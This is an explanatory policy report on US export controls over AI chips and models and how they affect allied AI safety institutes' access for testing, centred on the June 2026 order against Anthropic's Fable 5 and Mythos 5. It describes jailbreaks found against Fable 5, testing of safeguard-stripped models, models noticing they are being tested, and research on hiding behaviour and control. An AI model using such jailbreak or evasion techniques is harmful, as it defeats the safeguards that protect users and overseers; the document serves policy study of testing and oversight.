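# US export controls on AI chips and models, and allied governments' access for safety testing

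## What do government AI testers need from American companies?

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technology abroad, or on releasing them to foreign persons at home. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips from China, and in June 2026 it applied them to AI models from Anthropic, a leading American developer. Such controls can also affect American allies. Several allied governments run institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. American companies own most of the models these institutes want to test, and designed much of the computing hardware they use. So whether an institute in London or Tokyo can do its job depends partly on what US officials allow and partly on what a few companies agree to.

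### Britain's institute

The best-known of these bodies is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and made permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists its three jobs as evaluating advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. In this field, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The early list of subjects included a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, deceive its operators or copy itself.

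Ministers argued that a public body should test AI models because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models, and because tests touching national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. They did not make AISI a regulator, and it does not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises another £120 million but does not say over how many years. None of this gives AISI a right to access any company's model. The government admitted at the start that the institute's evaluations would depend on access to frontier systems, and it was relying on a pledge the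 leading companies had made to the Taskforce earlier in 2023.

AISI has since reached agreements on pre-release testing with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.) The agreements are voluntary (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*), so a company can stop sharing its models without breaking any law. Unlike the European Union, Britain has not given itself legal powers to demand access.

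### The American centre and the international network

The United States has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had a third official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

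CAISI also relies on companies' consent. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these agreements were not legally binding. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across the government.

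CAISI is small for a body with that role. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written a few months earlier, gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer also reports that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report of a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. Without published assessments, allied governments must rely on what Washington chooses to tell them about American testers' findings.

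The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Both belong to a group formed that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

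The network works mainly on testing methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the network's first guidance document, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable between testers, and getting a model's best performance. France's institute has separately published advice on what to test first when time, computing power and access are limited. Membership does not appear to come with access to models. CEPA reports that when Anthropic decided in spring 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, AISI was the only body outside the United States allowed to test it. Other countries may come to rely on AISI even more. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered them its expertise in late November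 2026.

### Six kinds of access

"Access" covers several different things, and an institute can have some of them without the rest.

A lot of testing requires only ordinary use of a model, in which testers send it prompts over the internet and read its replies while the model stays on the company's servers. To measure hacking ability, for instance, testers can give a model control of a computer on a closed practice network, set it a series of break-in tasks and count how many it completes. To test safeguards, they act as attackers and try to prompt the model into answering questions it should refuse. Once a model is on general sale, anyone with an account could in principle run these tests, but companies' terms of use tend to forbid the questions testers have to ask, so an institute still wants the developer's consent. Some models never go on general sale. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could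 withhold new AI models* reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only approved partners could use it.

Government testers need access before release so that developers can fix dangerous weaknesses before users can exploit them. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before the public got the model. Early results also give governments more time to respond. The week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government warned business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found the model substantially better at cyber offence than any it had assessed before. The developer decides when testers get access, and the White House may influence that decision.

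A tester may also need a version with the safeguards removed. Commercial models turn down many dangerous requests, partly because of how the company trained them and partly because separate filters screen what goes in and what comes out. Someone who asks such a model how to grow a pathogen learns that it refuses. That leaves open how much it knows, and how much a criminal would get out of it after breaking the safeguards or stealing the model. To find out, testers need the refusals trained away and the filters switched off, and NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models in something like this state. With a closed model, only the developer can produce such a version, and it has good reason to be careful about who receives one. (Testing the safeguards themselves calls for the opposite, the product exactly as customers will get it.)

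Testers also need technical information. A high score on a set of test questions means little if the answers were in the training data, and often only the developer knows whether they were. A tester who knows how the filters work can target their weak points instead of guessing. The model's full written reasoning, which companies often hide from customers or show only in summary, can reveal that the model has recognized it is being tested. AISI lists privileged access to companies' development approaches among its resources. Companies can withhold such details as trade secrets. American law may also restrict sharing them, because export controls cover technical know-how as well as goods.

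The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and whoever has them can run it. An institute with the weights on its own machines can train the model further to see what abilities emerge, or study its internal activity as it runs. It can also ask the model questions that draw on classified knowledge without showing them to the company. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. Developers of closed models rarely share their weights, since nobody can take back a stolen copy, and the US government could require a licence to send the weights abroad.

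Finally, institutes need chips for their own experiments. When AISI tests a closed model, most of the computation runs on the company's hardware. But AISI needs separate computing power to run open-weight models and to train small models for research on safeguards. It gets this from shared public facilities such as the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which runs on Nvidia chips. Computing power also affects how far to trust a result. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises an AISI briefing on how low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because they give it too little computing time to show what it can do. The British government sets the budget for this computing, but Nvidia controls the supply of chips, and Washington can decide where Nvidia may ship them.

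### How American export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In practice, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled items and writes the rules on who needs permission to export them. The rules can cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, which is how the US claims authority over chips that Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan. BIS can move fast because Congress exempted it from most ordinary court review and from the usual duty to publish draft rules for comment. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so companies tend to read unclear rules cautiously.

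Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use. A licence permits particular exports, and BIS can attach conditions to it. A licence exception is a standing rule that allows certain exports without an individual application if the exporter meets its terms. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets companies send many controlled items to about three dozen friendly countries, including Britain, if the buyer first signs a statement about how it will handle the items.

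BIS can also require a single company to get a licence, without issuing a general rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter that describes the exports covered. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. It took effect immediately, about six weeks before BIS published general rules on chips for China. These letters let the government act quickly, but BIS does not normally publish them, so an allied government may learn of one only when the company discloses it or stops delivering.

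A deemed export occurs when a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's home country. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The rule could apply to a British tester visiting an American developer or to a British engineer who works there.

Export control rules suit shipments of chips better than models running on a server. A tester in London who sends prompts to a data centre in Virginia receives text but not the software or the weights, so it is not obvious that anything controlled has left the United States.

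### How Washington can cut a tester off

The US government can restrict chips, restrict a model, or ask a company to withhold access to its model, and each of these affects an allied testing institute quite differently.

If US export controls on chips ever covered an ally, they would gradually limit its AI testing institute's own experiments and work on open-weight models, as its machines aged and could not be replaced. Testers could still use an American company's model over the internet, because the controls apply to hardware.

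An export control order on a model can cut off nearly everything else testers need at once, including ordinary use after release. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says the controls blocked their release to foreign nationals. Because such an order has a legal form, the developer can at least apply for a licence, and BIS can write an exception for allied testers.

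When the US government restricts access through an informal request, there is no licence to apply for. ITPro reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The companies could legally have refused, but a company that needs the government's goodwill on licences and contracts has reasons to comply. AISI had no legal right to the models because its agreements with the companies are voluntary. It can also be hard for AISI to tell whether a company is withholding a model because of such a request or by its own choice.

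## Do controls on chips limit allied testing and research?

Britain, Japan and most other allies with AI testing institutes can buy Nvidia's most powerful chips without an American licence. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, including Singapore and Kenya, which both belong to the international testing network. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. But since 19 November 2026 a narrower rule has required a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore.

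### Which chips and buyers need a licence

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of about 15,800. The main control starts at 4,800, according to Compute Law Blog. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area of silicon. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 at almost ten times the limit, which is consistent with the lower threshold. It gives the same multiple for the later H200, which has the same processor with more and faster memory.

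Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who owns the buyer. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and one country can be in several. Three groups trigger the licence requirement: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A country in one of these groups is exempt if it is also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of trusted partners, as Israel is. Britain is in A:5 and in none of the D groups.

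Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country has needed a licence for controlled chips wherever in the world it takes delivery. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that this rule still applied. A Chinese company's London subsidiary therefore needs a licence for chips that a British company can order without one.

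### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule of January 2025, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for countries the US government trusted. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) lists the 18 favoured places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers headquartered there faced almost no limits. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained barred, and all other countries were given quotas.

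Gibson Dunn explain that BIS favoured governments whose own export controls it thought strong enough to stop chips being diverted to China. Several NATO members, Israel and Singapore were therefore left off the list, despite their friendly relations with the United States.

Under the quota system, each buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS would normally grant licences for larger orders until the buyer's country reached its cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and normally refuse them after that. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that the small orders did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Data-centre operators that met strict security standards could apply for separate allowances.

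The table converts these figures into numbers of H100 chips by dividing each by the H100's score of about 15,800. It compares the results with Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that AISI can use, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 units. Each unit contains a processor of the H100's generation with roughly the same score.

| | TPP | In H100s | Compared with Isambard-AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence-free allowance, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 | 31% |
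| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 | 9 times |
| Country cap after an agreement | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 | 18 times |
| Isambard-AI | about 86,000,000 | 5,448 | |

A research body in a capped country would have needed a little over three years of licence-free orders to match Isambard-AI. With licences, its country could have imported enough chips for nine such machines, if commercial data centres had not used up the cap first. In a country with as many data centres as Singapore, they might well have. The Biden administration did have research buyers in mind when it set the small-order allowance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions universities and research organisations among those it expected to benefit. (Because the limits were in TPP, a buyer who wanted newer and faster chips would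 have got fewer of them.)

Of the countries in the testing network, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea were in the favoured group, but Singapore and Kenya were not. The European Union belongs to the network as a bloc. Its AI Office is in Belgium, a favoured country, but 17 of the EU's 27 members would have faced caps, so a researcher in Warsaw or Lisbon would have had a smaller allowance than one in Berlin.

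The rule also introduced a control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Isambard-AI would need to run continuously for about a year and a half to do that much training, assuming its chips averaged 40% of their top speed. A closed model trained that way in Bristol would still have come under American rules, because BIS claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere on controlled chips.

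The weights control had a fairly broad exception, though, which would have let American and allied companies send closed weights to recipients outside Macau and the D:5 countries without an individual licence, provided that the facility storing them met specified security standards. AISI could therefore have lawfully received an American company's weights if the company had been willing to send them.

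None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). BIS did not formally repeal the rule until 18 months later, through a new rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity in that period about which parts still applied.

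### What applies to allies since November 2026

BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power abroad. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been able to rent time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. Now a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Twelve million TPP is the computing power of about 750 H100s, or roughly a seventh of Isambard-AI.

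The requirement also covers data centres in allied countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not ban American chips there, but operators must know who their customers are. If an operator will not give its supplier enough information about them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers indirect customers, as when a British company rents chips to train models for a Chinese one. An operator whose chips are already installed needs permission for the change of use if it starts selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

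The chip controls should cause little trouble for a public computer that serves domestic researchers, but they could cause more for an institute that rents from a commercial cloud company. If that company also serves large Chinese customers, it may have to wait for licences before it can add chips, or give up some of those customers to avoid needing licences. Giving up those customers might leave more capacity for the others.

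Singapore's position changed much more. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil for any use, because BIS sees a higher risk of chips reaching prohibited users from there. Officials judge applications case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

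For a small public institute in Singapore, the new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which would have let it buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS has abolished that small-order exception, so the institute will generally need a licence to buy even one chip. It can still rent chips, because the new rule does not stop an American cloud company from importing them to Singapore and selling time on them to a public body there. Kenya, by contrast, no longer has a quota and is not on the new list, so it can order chips as freely as Britain can.

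BIS has reserved the right to add countries to the list, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites an earlier press report that also named Norway and South Africa, though neither seems to be in the rule as issued. Norway is a NATO member and was one of the 18 favoured countries in 2025, so if the report was right, officials at least considered licensing for a close ally.

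WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal power to do all of this. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It then backed a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS issued the rule anyway. The same doubt applies to its authority over testers who use a model online, but BIS had already restricted that kind of use in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models.

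The same rule removed the control on model weights and the exception that would have let companies send weights to allies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No published rule now specifically controls the weights of advanced closed models, but BIS can still send an individual company a letter requiring it to get a licence.

### Which research needs an institute's own chips

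Governments need very little hardware of their own for much of the testing they care about most. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on how far leading models could get through a simulated attack on a company's network. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a full attempt cost about £65. Testers need machines to run the simulated network and record results, but ordinary servers are enough. They also need little hardware to try to break a model's safeguards or ask it about dangerous biology.

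Chips matter once researchers need to examine a model's internals or change the model. Interpretability researchers, for example, use a model's internal activity to try to work out how it reaches its answers. Other researchers run training experiments, such as training a small model to hide something and then testing whether a detection method works on it. AISI's programme includes both kinds of work, under headings such as alignment (whether models behave as intended) and control (how to oversee a model that may not).

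Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, gives an idea of the hardware involved. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least 35 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The usual method of retraining the whole model needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also has to store the corrections it is making, so it takes at least 560 H100s. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need far fewer.

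Even full retraining of one of the largest open models would therefore take about a tenth of Isambard-AI's chips, or about a third of the number the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. The real total would be higher because the chips also need working memory and researchers want to run several experiments at once. But safety research on existing models takes far fewer chips than building a new frontier model, which the Diffusion Rule's caps were meant to keep in trusted countries.

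Testers can sometimes study an open-weight model before they have the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski record that AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due. The institutes may well have tested the model through remote access.

Extra chips do not help AISI much with closed models, because it would still need the weights or an arrangement to study the models on the company's own machines. Researchers can study an open model instead, and many findings probably carry over to closed models, but someone has to check that they do.

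### Have chip controls reduced allied safety research?

There is very little evidence that controls on chips have limited allied testing or research. No allied institute appears to have reported being refused a licence, waiting months for a delivery, or cancelling an experiment because of American rules. US partners and industry protested against the Diffusion Rule, but they objected to what it would do if it took effect. Britain completed its Isambard-AI supercomputer in July 2025, nearly three years after the first American controls on AI chips. Germany opened another, JUPITER, that September, with about 24,000 of the Nvidia units that Isambard-AI uses.

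Chip controls may still have smaller effects. Cautious suppliers may be slow to deal with unusual customers, and a government planning a supercomputer in 2025 could not be sure which parts of the Diffusion Rule would come back. Institutes might also keep quiet about these problems to avoid annoying the US government. These are reasonable guesses, but there is much better evidence that cost and shortage are obstacles.

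Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and the memory they use, which they attribute to heavy investment in AI development. They also cite estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such models. Even without BIS's rules, a public body would have to compete for chips with companies that can spend far more. AISI also shares Britain's public machines with other researchers, though its priority access shortens the wait.

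Export policy can still affect who gets scarce chips. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for some sales to China case by case. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* reports that the policy covers chips scoring below 21,000 TPP, including the H200. The Federal Register (2026) sets out conditions meant to protect American customers, including a cap on total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States. These conditions do not protect institutes in London or Tokyo waiting for the same chips, so in principle looser controls on China could hurt allied buyers more than tighter ones. It is unknown whether any institute has waited longer as a result.

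Singapore is the most likely place for a documented case of chip controls limiting an ally's testing or research, because its institute must now go through the licensing system to buy its own chips. The rule is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to know how BIS will treat an application from a government safety body. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so Singapore can still ask for an exemption for public research.

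## How did an export order cut off two models in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with strong safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected companies and agencies use Anthropic's most capable models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either version. In response, Anthropic switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

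### From launch to shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, several private organisations and the company's staff spent thousands of hours before launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the US government had then approved the release.

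Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrower jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took it to senior officials, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Accounts differ on what happened next. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official says the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with Anthropic says the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the request and the deadline came on Friday 12 June, the day Freifeld says the administration contacted the company.

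The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), describes a licence requirement for sending the models to any other country or to a foreign person anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement took effect immediately.

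Under the order, American citizens could have kept using both models, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many people reach a model indirectly, through other software that passes on their requests. If a bank's coding tool uses Fable 5, Anthropic may know which bank is paying but not which of its programmers are Canadian. Because mistakes could lead to prosecution, Anthropic's only safe option that evening was to block everyone from both models, though older Claude models stayed available.

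Lutnick seems to have expected this. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post on Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the company could not offer the model at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If so, he may have cared more about getting the model off the market than about keeping it from foreigners.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

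Freifeld reports that the letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The letter gave no facts to support this. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might happen within weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

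Anthropic thought the finding was minor. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, at least eight, could write the same exploit code. One of these was Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model, so shutting down Fable 5 did not keep this ability from Chinese intelligence. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

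Anthropic was testing its own product, and officials may have been worried about more than this one technique. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. Anthropic also thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who heard three days after launch that outsiders had bypassed one safeguard could reasonably wonder how long the others would hold. But the Commerce Department published no evidence at the time that the other safeguards were close to failing.

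AISI may have found problems of its own. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said AISI had found ways around the models' guardrails before launch, including some that could give users instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not address the peer's claim.

### How the models came back

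Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to a model and the model's replies, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

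On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government could choose its users by name, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

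The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that this followed security commitments by Anthropic. The company says these include giving US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and providing computing power for government testing. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". But an executive order earlier in June had made government testing voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing regime.

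### How the order worked in law

The June letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, lets BIS send an is-informed letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that a company's exports will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

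According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending the models out of the United States, moving them from one foreign country to another, transferring them within a foreign country, or releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. Anthropic had to apply through BIS's online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

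The order covered foreign organisations as well as individuals. Under the deemed-export rule, it covered a British engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office, just as it covered a tester at AISI in London. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The second letter removed this obstacle for Mythos 5 but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

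### Does using a model remotely count as an export?

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that when someone abroad uses a model remotely, access to a capability crosses the border but possession of the technology does not. The Commerce Department assumed in its order that giving such access was an export, but BIS had taken a different view of cloud computing for years.

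BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing power is not an export. Its letter shows that a company had asked whether the export rules covered its service at all, and whether it had to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS replied that providing computing capacity is a service, according to Nixon Peabody (2011). In November 2014, BIS (2014) considered software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. DeButts (2014), an export lawyer, read the answer as confirming that such use does not export the software to the user. Using a closed AI model over the internet looks very similar. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions, and a third from 2011, were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

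The 2011 opinion helps the government a little. It allowed foreign nationals to maintain a cloud company's servers without this counting as a deemed export of customers' data. But it also warned that giving them access to other controlled software or technology could require a licence, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud*. If the model itself is controlled technology, the question is whether prompting it counts as such access.

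Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not an export. The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, source code or design.

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable version of a program, even though skilled people can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that possibility does not create an export, it is hard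 to see why the possibility of distillation should.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so working attack code might qualify. This could justify blocking certain answers, but to justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers. The letter also applied the controls to the two models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build.

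The critics seem to have the stronger argument, at least under the existing rules. The House of Representatives evidently thought the law had a gap, because in January 2026 it passed the bill that would give BIS power over remote access. Still, Rozenshtein calls the government's overall legal framework plausible. Loveless (2026) points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software as well as goods.

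Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports the company's argument that no existing export classification covers cloud access to AI models. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided the question.

If the critics are right, AISI needs no American licence to prompt a model over the internet, though it would still need one for any weights or technical data that BIS controls. This may not help AISI much in practice, because Anthropic complied with the order within hours despite disagreeing with it, and other companies facing the same penalties would probably comply too.

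### Criticism and defence of the order

Some of the criticism was about secrecy, because the Commerce Department did not publish the letter. Lawyers had to guess at its legal basis until Bloomberg described its contents. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked in their own letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026) whether the department had followed the consultation process that Congress requires before new controls on an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence the department had relied on and who would decide when the models could return.

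The order also covered every foreign person, including those in Britain and Canada. The department based it on Section 744.22, which is about military intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, although it thinks BIS had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The firm suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in its category for new technologies, so that all developers know which abilities concern the agency.

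It is also reasonable to suspect, though not proven, that the government singled out Anthropic because of a grudge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order and said it proved the Pentagon right. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. However, on 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic.

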